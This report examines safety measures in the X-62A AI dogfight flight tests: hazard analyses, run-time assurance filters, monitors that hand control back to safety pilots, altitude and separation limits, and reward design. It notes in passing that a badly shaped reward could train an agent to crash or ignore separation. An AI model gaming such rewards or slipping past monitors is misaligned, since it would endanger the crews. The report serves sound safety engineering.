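# Safety pilots, flight limits and step-by-step buildup in the X-62A's AI dogfight tests

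## The X-62A dogfight tests and the terms of close air combat

The X-62A VISTA is a two-seat F-16 fighter that the US Air Force has modified so that computer programs can fly it with human pilots in the cockpit. Between December 2022 and September 2023, the Air Force and the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) used it to test machine-learning agents, which are programs that learned to fly the aircraft in simulation. The tests ended in mock dogfights against an F-16 flown by a human pilot. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* made the dogfights public in April 2024.

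The flights were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a DARPA program that began in 2019 and aimed to develop air combat automation that human pilots would trust. Its test case was the dogfight, a close-range fight between aircraft within sight of each other. The choice followed the way air forces train people. According to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), a pilot has to master the basic maneuvers of close combat before moving on to missions such as escort or the suppression of air defenses. The Air Force's own account, *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024), quotes Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot. He says the dogfight was a way to start testing this kind of program in the air, and that anyone who sees only a jet that can dogfight "misses the point."

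Fighters have carried simpler automation for years. The F-16's ground-collision system takes control and pulls up when the jet is about to hit the ground, following rules that engineers wrote and can check. A machine-learning agent learns its behavior by trial and error in simulated fights. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications* reports that Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, who managed ACE at DARPA, put the number of those fights in the billions. Engineers cannot fully explain why such an agent does what it does. The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air* reports a remark by Colonel James Valpiani, commandant of the Test Pilot School, in a DARPA video that neither civil nor military authorities have a way to certify such an agent for systems on which safe flight depends.

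ACE began in simulation. In August 2020 DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, a tournament of simulated F-16s among eight teams. The winning agent, from a small company called Heron Systems, then beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in a simulator. The victory had limited bearing on real flight because, as Defense News reported, the simulated agents had not yet learned either the limits that keep a pilot from breaking the jet or the training rules, the standing safety rules for practice air combat that also bind human pilots.

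DARPA had planned an intermediate step with smaller aircraft. Hefron dropped it once the X-62A became available and went straight to a full-size fighter, which he said saved a year or more, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The drawback, though DARPA does not describe it as one, was that people were on board from the first flight, so the jet's built-in protections had to work from then too.

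### The aircraft and the organizations

VISTA stands for Variable In-flight Simulator Test Aircraft. The jet first flew in 1992, and its purpose has always been to imitate other aircraft. In any F-16, the pilot's stick sends commands to a computer, which moves the control surfaces. In VISTA, engineers can have another computer calculate how a different aircraft would respond to the same commands and move the surfaces so that the jet responds that way. Test pilots can thus sample the handling of an aircraft they have never flown.

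The X-62A's flight controls turned out to suit machine-learning agents very well. Que Harris, Lockheed Martin's lead flight-controls engineer for the jet, explained in the DARPA video that an agent sends its commands to a part of the flight controls she called a "sandbox", as if to a simulated model of the aircraft. In the dogfight tests the X-62A, a much-altered F-16, imitated an F-16, so for an agent that had only flown a simulated F-16, flying the jet was similar to flying in simulation. The Air Force renamed the jet from NF-16D to X-62A in 2021 as part of an upgrade that added equipment for autonomous control.

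The US Air Force Test Pilot School at Edwards Air Force Base in California operates the X-62A with contract support from Calspan, an aerospace testing company. Lockheed Martin worked with DARPA and the Air Force to fit the agents into the jet. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) contributed a second set of agents from its own program.

DARPA named four groups whose ACE agents flew in December 2022: EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI (which had bought Heron Systems the year before) and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. A fifth team came from the Air Force's AI partnership with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. According to *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), that team formed in 2022 and within six months had trained a liquid time-constant network, a neural network whose speed of response varies with its input, to fly live. The X-62A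 could carry several agents at once, so the two pilots on board could switch between them in flight.

DARPA was also studying whether pilots trusted an agent to handle the close fight while they managed the wider battle. At the University of Iowa, Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers with cockpit sensors that recorded their bodily responses, which researchers hoped would show whether that trust was real.

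### Three test windows and a disputed count

The first window ran from 1 to 16 December 2022 and included 12 flights by AFRL's count, shared by two programs. Both programs' agents flew against simulated opponents. ACE agents fought at close range, while agents from AFRL's Autonomous Air Combat Operations program (AACO) flew one-on-one engagements beyond visual range. Engineers could swap the software in minutes, so crews sometimes flew tests for both programs within hours of each other. AFRL did not break down the 12 flights by program.

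A second test window followed in April 2023. In September 2023 the X-62A spent two weeks flying against a crewed F-16, beginning with defensive maneuvers and ending with nose-to-nose passes. Officials have not released the results of those fights.

According to most accounts, the whole campaign took 21 flights. Kohler writes that the team changed over 100,000 lines of flight-critical software "across 21 test flights" in total, and both Defense News and The War Zone date the 21 flights from December 2022 to September 2023. Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the agents completed 21 "non-dogfight" missions before the dogfight phase began. The official wording is more reliable. The magazine's description is also hard to reconcile with AFRL's account of December 2022, when ACE agents were already dogfighting, though only against simulated opponents.

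The official total of 21 flights is not enough to work out how many were flown in April and September. If it includes all 12 December flights, nine remain for those two months together. If it covers only ACE, and some of the December flights were AACO's, more than nine remain. Neither Kohler nor the press reports give a figure for September alone. The number of flights is also a poor measure of the number of fights, since Hefron said each December flight contained numerous test points, with varying starting conditions and opponents.

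The X-62A made more ACE flights in 2024. That May it carried Secretary of the Air Force Frank Kendall at more than 550 miles per hour in pursuit of a crewed jet, as Copp (2024) reported in *AI-controlled fighter jet takes Air Force secretary on historic ride*. By 2026 agents on the X-62A were using a live infrared sensor to find their targets, and *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports 27 intercepts in eight flights. That July, DARPA (2026) announced that an agent was flying an F-16 from the ordinary fleet, one of a group that the Air Force had converted under its VENOM program.

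### Offensive, defensive, head-on

A fighter's gun points forward, so an aircraft behind its opponent can shoot while the opponent cannot shoot back. Most of dogfighting therefore consists of getting behind the other aircraft and staying there, using techniques pilots call basic fighter maneuvers. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (2024) treats dogfighting as a three-dimensional geometry problem within the physical limits of the aircraft and the pilots.

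If jet A is two miles directly behind jet B at the same height, and both are flying north at 600 miles per hour, A is in the offensive position and B is in the defensive one. The distance between them stays the same until A speeds up. If A accelerates to 660 miles per hour, the gap shrinks at 60 miles per hour, and A catches B in two minutes.

If B instead turns around to face A, and A slows back down to 600 miles per hour, their speeds add, so the gap shrinks at 1,200 miles per hour, or 1,760 feet per second. The jets meet in six seconds. This is a high-aspect set-up. Pilots measure aspect as an angle from the opponent's tail, so it is zero when they are directly behind the other aircraft and 180 degrees when the two are nose to nose. The moment the jets pass each other is the merge, and the speed at which the gap shrinks is the closure.

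For any other arrangement on the way to the merge, a short formula gives the closure:

closure = V_A cos a + V_B cos b

V_A and V_B are the two speeds. The angle a lies between A's direction of flight and the straight line from A to B, and b is the same angle measured at B. When the jets fly head-on, both angles are zero and the speeds add. In the tail chase, b is 180 degrees, its cosine is −1, and B's speed is subtracted from A's. If B crosses A's path at a right angle, B's speed adds nothing and the closure equals A's speed. After the merge, the closure turns negative because the jets are moving apart, and each starts a hard turn to get behind the other. Both angles and the closure then change from second to second.

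Kohler says that the September 2023 fights brought the aircraft "as close as 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour". Defense News took this as the speed of the jets. It makes more sense as closure, with two jets meeting head-on at around 600 miles per hour each. A fighter loses speed when it turns hard, and 1,200 miles per hour is close to an F-16's top speed. This is an inference, and the official text does not settle it. The "Mach 2" in Air & Space Forces Magazine is probably a mistake, because twice the speed of sound is more than 1,300 miles per hour even in the cold air at 36,000 feet.

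The 2,000-foot margin was wide by the standards of ordinary training. Typical rules forbid human pilots to come within 500 feet of each other in practice air combat, according to Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) in *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*.

### Why practice dogfights kill people

In practice dogfights, two fast aircraft fly close together while each pilot tries to surprise the other, and some collide. DARPA's 2024 video shows a chart of mishaps and deaths in F-16 and F/A-18 dogfight training between 2000 and 2016. The War Zone published the frame but did not give the totals in its text. Valpiani told reporters that the two fleets had had dozens of midair collisions over the last few decades.

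According to historical Air Force data in Wetsig's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology*, flying into the ground accounts for roughly half of F-16 losses and 75 percent of pilot deaths. Midair collisions are the second-largest cause, at about 24 percent of losses. In the same article, Kevin Price, a retired F-16 pilot at AFRL, says the Air Force has lost on average one F-16 a year to midair collisions, most recently in 2016.

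These numbers are not fully consistent. A later AFRL article, Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024), repeats the figure of 75 percent of deaths but attributes only 26 percent of aircraft losses to ground collisions, perhaps because it counts other aircraft besides the F-16. Air & Space Forces Magazine lists 338 F-16s as destroyed between 1975 and 2019. If midair collisions caused 24 percent of those losses, they destroyed about 81 aircraft, or nearly two a year. Price's lower average may cover a later, safer period.

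Turner and colleagues say that most of the Air Force's midair collisions happen in training. Mapes (2017), in *Fighter/Attack Midair Collision Prevention with the Automatic Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, a resolution for the Aerospace Medical Association, adds that 94 percent of those involving fighter and attack aircraft are between participants in the same exercise. Not all of these collisions happened in dogfights, and neither source separates one-on-one fights from other kinds of practice, such as two jets working together against a third. In *Why U.S. Fighter Jets Keep Dropping Out of the Sky* (June 2016), The Daily Beast counted at least 12 Navy and Air Force fighters destroyed or badly damaged in training collisions over ten years, and at least two pilots killed.

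In February 2008, two F-15s collided nearly head-on in a mock dogfight over the Gulf of Mexico. Neither pilot saw the collision coming, and one died. Investigators partly blamed a lack of recent practice, because the Air Force had grounded the fleet for months beforehand. In August 2013, off Maryland, the pilot of a trailing F-16 misjudged his speed and hit the jet ahead at a low closing speed. Over Kansas in October 2014, a student with 106 hours in the F-16 lost sight of his instructor, who was on the same side in the exercise. They collided 16 seconds later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

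A practice fight can also destroy a jet without a collision. A U.S. Air Force accident report describes the loss of an F-16 from Fresno, California, during the third one-on-one engagement of a training flight. The pilot got into a nose-high position with too little airspeed and ejected with minor injuries, and the jet crashed. Pilots also black out from the g-forces of a hard turn, or fix their attention on the opponent and fly into the ground.

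An AI agent can misjudge closure or run out of airspeed, although it cannot black out or lose proficiency when the fleet is grounded. In the September 2023 flights, such a mistake could have endangered at least three people, two in the X-62A and one in the opposing F-16.

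## Finding the hazards and deciding who guards against each

Before a test aircraft flies, the team lists what could go wrong and assigns a person or device to guard against each hazard. For ordinary flight software, engineers do much of this work through certification. They write down what the software must do, trace each line of code to one of those requirements, and show the evidence to an aviation authority. This procedure doesn't work for a learned agent, because its behavior depends on a mass of numerical weights set during training, and engineers cannot trace any of them to a requirement. This is why Colonel Valpiani said in 2024 that no route to certification existed.

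### The certification gap in 2026

Valpiani's statement still appears to hold for civil aviation, at least in Europe. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) proposed its first specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. These prepare the industry for AI that assists people and AI that collaborates with them, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA Publishes Its First Regulatory Proposal on Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (2025). A second proposal, planned for 2026, would add the general framework to the rules for each branch of aviation. EASA (2026) still listed the specifications as a proposed amendment when it told Asian and Pacific regulators about its approach in September 2026.

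Industry is writing its own standard. An SAE International committee explained in *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* why engineers cannot rely on the existing standards for AI. The follow-up document, on machine learning, has been delayed or may yet be. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were aiming for June 2026, while EUROCAE's *WG-114* page gave the end of 2026. Even a finished standard only offers manufacturers a method that an authority may accept. The military half of Valpiani's statement is harder to check, because armed forces approve their own aircraft and publish little about individual decisions.

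Because the X-62A flights were an experiment, the team needed approval only for a particular set of flights under particular conditions, not a certificate. Testing alone could not realistically have proved the agent safe. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) write in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* that conventional verification of an autonomous controller may take hundreds of billions of hours. The figure comes from a study of self-driving cars, so it is at best a rough guide to scale. Since nobody could be sure that the agent's next command would be safe, protection had to come from the equipment and people around it.

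### From losses to requirements

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for working out what that equipment and those people must do. It is based on engineer Nancy Leveson's account of how accidents happen. Older methods look for parts that might fail, while STPA also looks for accidents that can happen when every part works as designed but the combination is dangerous.

Bowers and Thomas illustrate the difference in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft* with a teaching example about a drone whose software abandons a landing if it estimates that the crosswind is too strong. The software has no crosswind measurement, so it infers the wind from how much the aircraft slips sideways at altitude. It abandons a landing with little fuel left. The remote operator could force the drone to land, but has a report that the wind on the ground is acceptable, so expects a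 normal landing and waits. The drone may then run out of fuel even though nothing has broken.

Hobbs and Heiner of the Air Force Research Laboratory and five outside co-authors applied the method to a hypothetical flight test nicknamed Have Leash. A neural network would fly either the X-62A or a Learjet into formation with a crewed lead aircraft. A run-time assurance filter, a simpler program that checks the network's commands in flight and corrects unsafe ones, would keep the aircraft away from the lead and inside the test range. A safety pilot on board would watch and take back control if needed.

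The analysis begins with losses, the outcomes that nobody involved will accept. Hobbs and colleagues list five:

- death or injury
- damage to property on the ground
- damage to the aircraft or its destruction
- the consequences of entering prohibited airspace
- failure to achieve the goals of the test

The analysis works back from the losses to hazards, the conditions that can produce a loss when circumstances are bad. Four of the six hazards endanger people or aircraft: coming too close to another aircraft or the ground, losing control, leaving the permitted airspace, and maneuvering violently enough to injure the pilot or damage the structure. The other two are losing data and not flying test points as planned. Reversing a hazard gives a safety constraint, so "aircraft loses control" becomes "aircraft shall maintain control."

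Because this scheme counts a failed test as a loss, a monitor that disconnects the network too readily creates a hazard. The crew has to fly again to collect the missing data, and every extra flight carries risk.

The next step is a diagram of who controls what. In Have Leash, the network sends its commands to the filter, which passes them on or substitutes the closest safe command. The filter's output and the safety pilot's commands both go to a selector, which switches control of the aircraft between them. A separate monitor checks that the aircraft stays within its envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads in which it may fly, and signals the selector when to hand over to the pilot.

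For every command in the diagram, the analysts ask when it would be dangerous to give it, withhold it, give it too early or too late, or continue it for the wrong length of time. They call each dangerous case an unsafe control action, then write scenarios that explain how it could happen and requirements that would prevent it.

### One unsafe action, worked through

If the network is closing on the lead aircraft too fast and the safety pilot asks for control, but the monitor does not send the selector a switch command, the network keeps flying toward the other jet. Hobbs and colleagues record this unsafe action as the monitor failing to send a switch command when the pilot has asked for control or the aircraft has broken a limit. It can lead to any of the four dangerous hazards, and from there to a death or a destroyed aircraft.

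The scenario is a fault in the monitor. This fault is so serious because, as the diagram shows, the pilot's request to take over travels through the same monitor that provides the automatic protection, so a single failure could remove both. The requirement is that the system must tell the pilot about any fault in the monitor, and the switch must default to pilot control when a fault is present.

The default handover matters more than the warning, because a pilot who knows about the fault still has to take the controls. It also has to work when the monitor has stopped completely, so the selector would have to hand over control whenever the monitor's signal stops. Hobbs and colleagues state this rule for a filter that stops sending commands.

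The network might also command something dangerous because its training did not account for the safety limits, so its trainers must penalize dangerous commands or train it with the filter running. The safety pilot might lose sight of the lead aircraft and take over too late, so the pilot must end the test if distracted or unable to see the other aircraft for too long.

The exercise also led the team to add signals that showed the pilot what the network and the filter were doing. The team added a check, before each test point, that the aircraft was starting far enough from the lead and the range boundary for the filter to protect it.

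Have Leash is an imperfect model for a dogfight because it assumes no adversary and its lead aircraft flies a pre-planned path. In a dogfight the other pilot tries to be unpredictable, which makes separation much harder to guarantee. Hobbs and colleagues also call their requirements a work in progress.

### Three layers on an uncrewed jet

Bowers, of the Air Force's 40th Flight Test Squadron, and Thomas, of MIT, describe an STPA for a system that did fly. The team ran it on a three-part safety scheme before machine-learning agents first flew the XQ-58A, a large uncrewed jet, in July 2023.

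The first safeguards were in the aircraft. Its flight computer disabled the agent if the jet exceeded speed or altitude limits, and clipped each of the agent's commands to a permitted range. The next were in the autonomy software. Engineers trained the agent in simulation to respect the limits, and the agent disabled itself if it broke them. The remaining safeguards were test procedures. A remote pilot could disable the agent at any time and had to do so if the jet passed an abort limit, and the team received a briefing on unsafe things the agent might do.

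The analysts assumed that the agent "could do anything at any time" and asked whether the protections would still work. They found three weaknesses. The clipping limited the size of each command but did not account for dangerous combinations of commands or for oscillations that grew over time. The aircraft's built-in speed and altitude bounds were hard to change, so the team could not test them without flying to the real limits. The remote pilot's display showed that autonomy mode was on, but this did not always mean the agent was in control.

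Bowers and Thomas judged the scheme "effective but imperfect." Its gaps left the team relying on extra procedures that Bowers and Thomas considered heavy-handed, and they recommended doing the analysis while engineers can still change the design. The X-62A may have needed fewer extra procedures because it already had a place for experimental controllers. This is an inference, since neither the Have Leash paper nor the XQ-58A slides document the hazard analysis for the ACE flights.

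### The safety review at Edwards

The test team does its own hazard analysis, and the Air Force requires outsiders to check it. The Air Force Test Center (2022) sets the rules for Edwards in an instruction that covers any test using the center's aircraft, people or airspace, which should include the X-62A flights. The center issued this edition on 23 November 2022, eight days before the first ACE test window opened, so the reviewers may have worked from the 2018 edition. The 412th Test Wing (2023), the unit at Edwards, later added local rules that also apply to the Test Pilot School's curriculum flights. The *412th Test Wing Test Safety Handbook* (Demsher, 2025) still lists the 2022 instruction among the current references.

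The team first identifies hazards that the test itself creates or makes worse, which normally excludes bird strikes. For a new system, though, the center tells teams to treat the hazards of initial testing as specific to the test, because nobody has yet established what normal operation looks like. Collision is a familiar danger when two F-16s train together, but it would presumably need its own analysis when a learned agent flies one of them.

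For each such hazard, the team writes down the causes, the effects, controls that stop the causes from producing the hazard, and corrective actions in case it happens anyway. The center prefers to design the danger out of the test, then to change the test method, for instance through a gradual buildup, then to add safety devices, and then to use warnings and monitoring. Procedures and training come last, for cases where changing the design or method is impractical, which fits Bowers and Thomas's complaint about relying on them.

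The team then grades each hazard by severity and probability, assuming the safeguards are in place. A midair collision is catastrophic, the worst of four severity grades, because it can kill people or destroy an aircraft, so its risk level depends on how likely the reviewers think it is over the period the approval covers. The risk is High if the probability is above one in a thousand, Medium if it is between one in a thousand and one in a million, and Low if it is below one in a million. Given the record of collisions in dogfight training, a series of fights against a human pilot seems unlikely to earn a Low rating.

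A speaker in DARPA's 2024 video, whom The War Zone could not identify, said the X-62A's safety features let the team take "elevated technical risks." The Test Center uses "elevated risk" to mean Medium or High risk, but the speaker may have been referring to the technology, not that scale.

The probabilities are mostly judgments. The center acknowledges that teams can rarely calculate them with confidence for new and unproven systems, and it also tells reviewers to consider "unknown unknowns". Estimating the probabilities is harder when an agent's designers cannot fully explain its behavior, which gives reviewers a reason to rely more on safeguards that work the same way whatever the agent does.

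An independent safety review board examines the team's proposal. Its members must have no stake in the test's success, and the commander who will decide should normally stay away from the meeting to avoid influencing them. A squadron commander can approve Low-risk tests, and a group commander can approve Medium-risk ones. High-risk tests go to the Test Center commander, who may delegate the decision to the wing commander. If a reviewer disagrees with the board, the approving commander should hear about it.

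If the aircraft exceeds a safety limit, or behaves worse than simulation predicted in a way that affects safety, the team must halt the test points concerned and consult an independent safety officer. Once the officer confirms the problem, only the approving commander or someone more senior can restart them. Because the agents had learned everything in simulation, a mismatch between simulated and real flight was one of the more likely surprises.

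A safety plan also goes back for review when test conditions change or someone finds a new hazard. The War Zone reports that the ACE team reprogrammed its agents almost daily. This is an inference, but the team may have been able to do so despite a slow review process because its safety plan relied on limits, monitors and pilots outside the agent. Such a plan could stay the same while the software changed. If it had relied on how a particular version of an agent behaved, each new version might have needed another review.

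### Hazards, safeguards and who acts

The table lists the main hazards of a dogfight test and the safeguards against them. A safety trip is an automatic monitor that disengages the agent and returns control to a human pilot when the aircraft nears a set limit. The last column shows what officials disclosed about ACE and what is inferred from the Have Leash design.

| Hazard | Safeguard | Who or what acts | Basis for ACE |
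|---|---|---|---|
| Midair collision | Minimum separation, training rules, safety trip, pilots keeping each other's jets in sight | Monitor, safety pilot, or the pilot of the opposing F-16 | Officials disclosed the trips and the training rules, as The War Zone reports; the rest is inferred |
| Ground impact | Minimum altitude, safety trip | Monitor, then safety pilot | Officials disclosed trips against hitting the ground |
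| Overstress (turning hard enough to damage the jet) | Limit on load factor, the lift on the jet divided by its weight | Monitor, then safety pilot | Officials disclosed envelope limits in general; Hobbs and colleagues give load factor as an example of what the monitor watches |
| Loss of control | Trips on airspeed and on the angle at which air meets the jet; return to normal F-16 handling | Monitor disengages the agent, safety pilot recovers the jet | Hobbs and colleagues describe this for the X-62A in general |
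| Leaving the range | Boundary in the software, position checks from the ground | Filter, safety pilot or test conductor | Inferred |
| Agent fault | Fault warning, switch that defaults to pilot control | Selector, then safety pilot | Inferred |

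## Setting altitude, separation and airspeed limits and teaching them to the agent

Two of the safeguards in a dogfight test are a minimum altitude and a minimum distance between the jets. The Air Force has not published the numbers it used for the ACE dogfights, but Shield AI, one of the companies whose agents flew, has published two. Its case study *Autonomy for the World* (2025), by Chris Graham, a lead machine-learning engineer at the company, mentions "knock-it-off" criteria, including an altitude floor of 10,000 feet and a gap of at least 1,000 feet between the X-62A and any other jet. "Knock it off" is the radio call that ends a practice fight at once, and the criteria are the conditions that require someone to make it.

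The Air Force has not confirmed either figure. Graham gives the two limits as examples, so there were presumably others. He does not say whether they applied in September 2023 or only later, and his article opens with the flight that carried Secretary Kendall in May 2024. He also does not say whether the 10,000 feet is measured from the ground or from sea level, a difference of about 2,300 feet at Edwards.

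Officials said the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other in September 2023, The War Zone reported, but the rules may have let them come considerably closer. That distance is consistent with a minimum separation of 500, 1,000 or 2,000 feet.

The Kendall flight is harder to reconcile with Shield AI's figure. Copp, who covered it for the Associated Press, wrote that the two jets raced "within 1,000 feet of each other", which would be closer than the limit allowed. She probably rounded the number, but the team may also have lowered the minimum by then.

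### The rules for human pilots

The obvious standard for comparison is the training rules that human pilots follow, which are in the U.S. Air Force's *Air Operations Rules and Procedures* (2022). The version current during the tests was dated 29 November 2022, two days before the first ACE test window opened. A speaker in the DARPA video said the campaign had not violated the training rules. The speaker did not name a document but was probably referring to this manual.

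Pilots must stay at least 5,000 feet above the ground to fight with no restrictions beyond the limits of their own aircraft. Below that height they may practice, but they may not roll or make exaggerated vertical maneuvers, and a defending pilot has to stay level or climb. Fighters must normally stay at least 500 feet apart, or 1,000 feet at night, in bad weather and for students on their basic courses. Crewed aircraft must also stay 1,000 feet from a remotely piloted aircraft, even when their pilots can see it and are in radio contact with its crew.

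Shield AI's separation limit is thus twice the normal one, and its floor is twice as high if Graham means height above the ground. The Air Force asks for the same 1,000-foot distance from students and from crews flying near a drone. This may be a coincidence, since nobody has explained where the number came from.

The Air Force also has a milder call than "knock it off", which is "terminate". Pilots use it when someone has gone below the minimum altitude or inside the minimum range without putting anyone in danger. Shield AI lists both breaches as knock-it-off criteria, so the ACE team may have treated any breach as dangerous. The difference is small in a one-on-one fight, because after either call both pilots stop maneuvering and move to a safe altitude.

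| Limit | Public figure for the X-62A | Rule for human pilots | What it mainly guards against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum altitude | 10,000 ft, above ground or sea level not stated (Shield AI) | 5,000 ft above ground for unrestricted fights | Hitting the ground |
| Minimum separation | 1,000 ft (Shield AI) | 500 ft, or 1,000 ft for students, at night and in bad weather | Midair collision |
| Minimum airspeed | None | Varies by aircraft type | Loss of control, too little lift to pull out of a dive |
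| Load factor | None | Varies by aircraft type | Structural damage, crew blackout |
| Dive angle | None | 45 degrees at 5,000 ft above ground, less below | Hitting the ground |
| Gun attack from ahead | None | Attacker stops inside 9,000 ft | Midair collision |

### How much height a dive costs

The altitude floor gives a diving jet room to level out. How much room it needs depends on its speed V and load factor n.

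Take a jet in a dive at an angle θ below the horizon. Its lift bends the flight path upward, and part of its weight works against the lift. The path therefore swings toward level at a rate of g(n − cos θ)/V, where g is the acceleration of gravity. Meanwhile, the jet loses height at a rate of V sin θ. Dividing the second rate by the first gives the height lost for each small change of angle. Adding these up from a vertical dive to level flight, with speed and load factor constant, gives:

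height lost = (V²/g) · ln(n/(n − 1))

At 600 miles per hour, or 880 feet per second, V²/g is about 24,070 feet. At 5 g the logarithm is 0.223, so the jet loses about 5,400 feet before it is level. This speed and load factor are realistic for the X-62A, since Copp reports more than 550 miles per hour and 5 g on the Kendall flight.

Speed matters most because the altitude needed to recover rises with the square of speed. At 400 miles per hour and the same 5 g, the jet needs only 2,400 feet. A harder pull also reduces the altitude needed. At 600 miles per hour, the jet needs 9,800 feet to recover at 3 g and 3,700 feet at 7 g.

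The formula is only a guide, because a real jet's speed changes as it pulls out. It also leaves out the time before the pull begins. A jet flying straight down at 600 miles per hour loses another 880 feet for every second of delay.

If Shield AI's floor is 10,000 feet above the ground, a jet that crosses it in this dive has 4,600 feet to spare after the pull-out, which gives a person or device about five seconds to notice the problem and react. If the floor is 10,000 feet above sea level, the jet is only about 7,700 feet above the airfield when it crosses, leaving less than three seconds, and less still over the higher ground nearby. The floor could plausibly be measured from sea level, because that is the height a pilot's altimeter normally shows.

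The jet in this example needs 5,400 feet to recover, so the human pilots' floor of 5,000 feet would not save it. A separate rule prevents such dives by requiring pilots to reduce any dive to 45 degrees or less before they pass 5,000 feet above the ground. Below that, the steepest dive allowed, in degrees, is one percent of the height in feet, so at 3,000 feet it is 30 degrees.

For a dive that is not vertical, the logarithm becomes ln((n − cos θ)/(n − 1)). Recovering from 45 degrees at the same speed and load takes about 1,700 feet, so a 5,000-foot floor leaves plenty of room. To reduce a vertical dive to 45 degrees by 5,000 feet, a pilot would have to start pulling at about 8,700 feet. A floor of 10,000 feet above the ground is slightly higher than that, but one of 10,000 feet above sea level is too low. A jet that first reacted there would recover safely but break the dive-angle rule.

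In the Have Leash design, Hobbs and colleagues assumed that set minimum and maximum altitudes would prevent any collision with terrain. This holds only if the minimum altitude allows for the fastest dive and the weakest pull-up the team expects. No maximum altitude for the ACE dogfights is public.

### Separation, airspeed and load

A separation limit gives the pilots room for error in judging where the other jet is going. It also helps keep an aircraft out of the turbulent air behind its opponent's engine. Hobbs and colleagues had a separate criterion for this in Have Leash.

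Distance alone gives little protection when jets meet head-on. Closing at 1,200 miles per hour, two aircraft cover 1,000 feet in just over half a second, so they must already be on paths that will keep them far enough apart. Under the rules for human pilots, each steers to the right unless that would make their paths cross, and the pilot whose nose is higher tries to pass above. An attacker must also give up a gun attack inside 9,000 feet if the angle from the target's tail is more than 135 degrees. This nearly rules out head-on gunshots, which require the attacker to point straight at an oncoming aircraft.

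Nobody has published an airspeed limit for the ACE dogfights. The training rules tell pilots to stop if they are below 5,000 feet, within five nautical miles of an opponent and slower than the minimum for their type of aircraft, but leave that minimum to the type manuals. The latest edition of the F-16 manual is the U.S. Air Force's *AFMAN11-2F-16V3* (2026).

Minimum airspeed and minimum altitude depend on each other, because a wing's maximum lift grows with the square of speed. A jet that can pull at most 5 g at one speed can pull only 1.25 g at half that speed. In the dive formula, the height lost increases steeply as n approaches 1, so a slow jet close to the floor may be in more danger than its altitude alone would indicate.

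If the jet flies too fast, the wing can produce more lift than the structure can stand, and a program that commands a hard turn may bend or break the jet. An F-16's limit is 9 g. The X-62A's limit during experiments was probably lower, since Hobbs and colleagues say its simulation system holds a test inside a smaller envelope than the F-16's own, so that the safety pilot has room to recover. The 5 g that Kendall felt on one flight is weak evidence of the maximum.

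### Putting the limits into the agent

The early simulated agents had not learned the training rules or the jet's structural limits. If a simulator has no rules against overloading the jet, training will favor a turn that would tear the wings off whenever that turn wins fights. Hefron told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the team added rules on how "not to break the airplane" before live flights began. According to Defense News, the early agents also had not learned weapons engagement zones, the areas from which a shot counts as valid.

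Officials have described the fix only in outline. According to Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024), the team worked to write safety algorithms for the agent and also put fail-safes in place. Published research on simulated air combat describes in more detail how engineers do this.

Engineers usually teach these limits through reinforcement learning. Many times a second, the agent receives data about the two aircraft and sends a command, and the simulator returns a number called the reward. Over many fights, the training algorithm adjusts the agent's weights so that commands that led to more reward become more likely. To teach a limit, engineers subtract from the reward when the aircraft breaks it. Hobbs and colleagues call such limits soft safety constraints, meaning they are desirable but not required.

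The reward is usually a sum. *BVR Sim* (2026), which describes an open training environment for air combat, writes it as

r = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Each r scores one aspect of the flight, such as closing on the opponent, surviving or keeping a safe altitude. Each weight w sets how much that aspect counts. If an engineer sets the weight for altitude safety to zero, the software stops computing that term, and the agent's only incentive to avoid the ground is that crashing loses the fight.

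Engineers can also end a simulated flight when the aircraft crosses a boundary. In Gregory Search's *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a simulated F-16 flies down a narrow tunnel, and the run restarts when the jet touches a wall. Ending the run penalizes the agent only if it would, on average, have gained points by continuing. If it was losing points every second, crashing early would reduce its total loss, so training could teach it to crash.

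In *Enhanced Flight Envelope Protection* (2024), a program learned to keep a simulated F-16 within its limits. It earned 0.1 points at every step for staying in flight, so if a run ended early, it lost all the points it would have earned later. The reward also included a factor of 0.9 to keep the program from getting close to the limit. If the limit were 9 g, for instance, the reward would start to discourage it at 8.1 g.

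Small choices in the reward can leave out a limit. *An Imitative Reinforcement Learning Framework for Pursuit-Lock-Launch Missions* (2024) uses a reward with five terms, one of which penalizes flying too high or too low. The agent is rewarded for a kill only if its missile hits, so it earns nothing for ramming. But another term penalizes the agent in proportion to its distance from the opponent, and no term penalizes coming too close. An agent trained with this reward would have little reason to stay 1,000 feet away.

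A cruder method is to limit the agent's commands before they reach the aircraft. Search says the ACE agents controlled the stick, rudder and throttle, as a pilot does, and an engineer can cap any of those. In the F-16 envelope study, the program's pitch command could not exceed 20 degrees per second nose-down or 30 nose-up.

A fixed cap on pitch rate doesn't protect the jet at every speed. An aircraft that actually pitched up at 30 degrees per second at 600 miles per hour would pull about 15 g. Capping load factor avoids this problem. That is possible when the agent commands load factor directly, as a neural network did on a simulated X-62A in *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024). The XQ-58A team clipped its agent's commands, but whether the ACE team did is not public.

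### The gunshot rule

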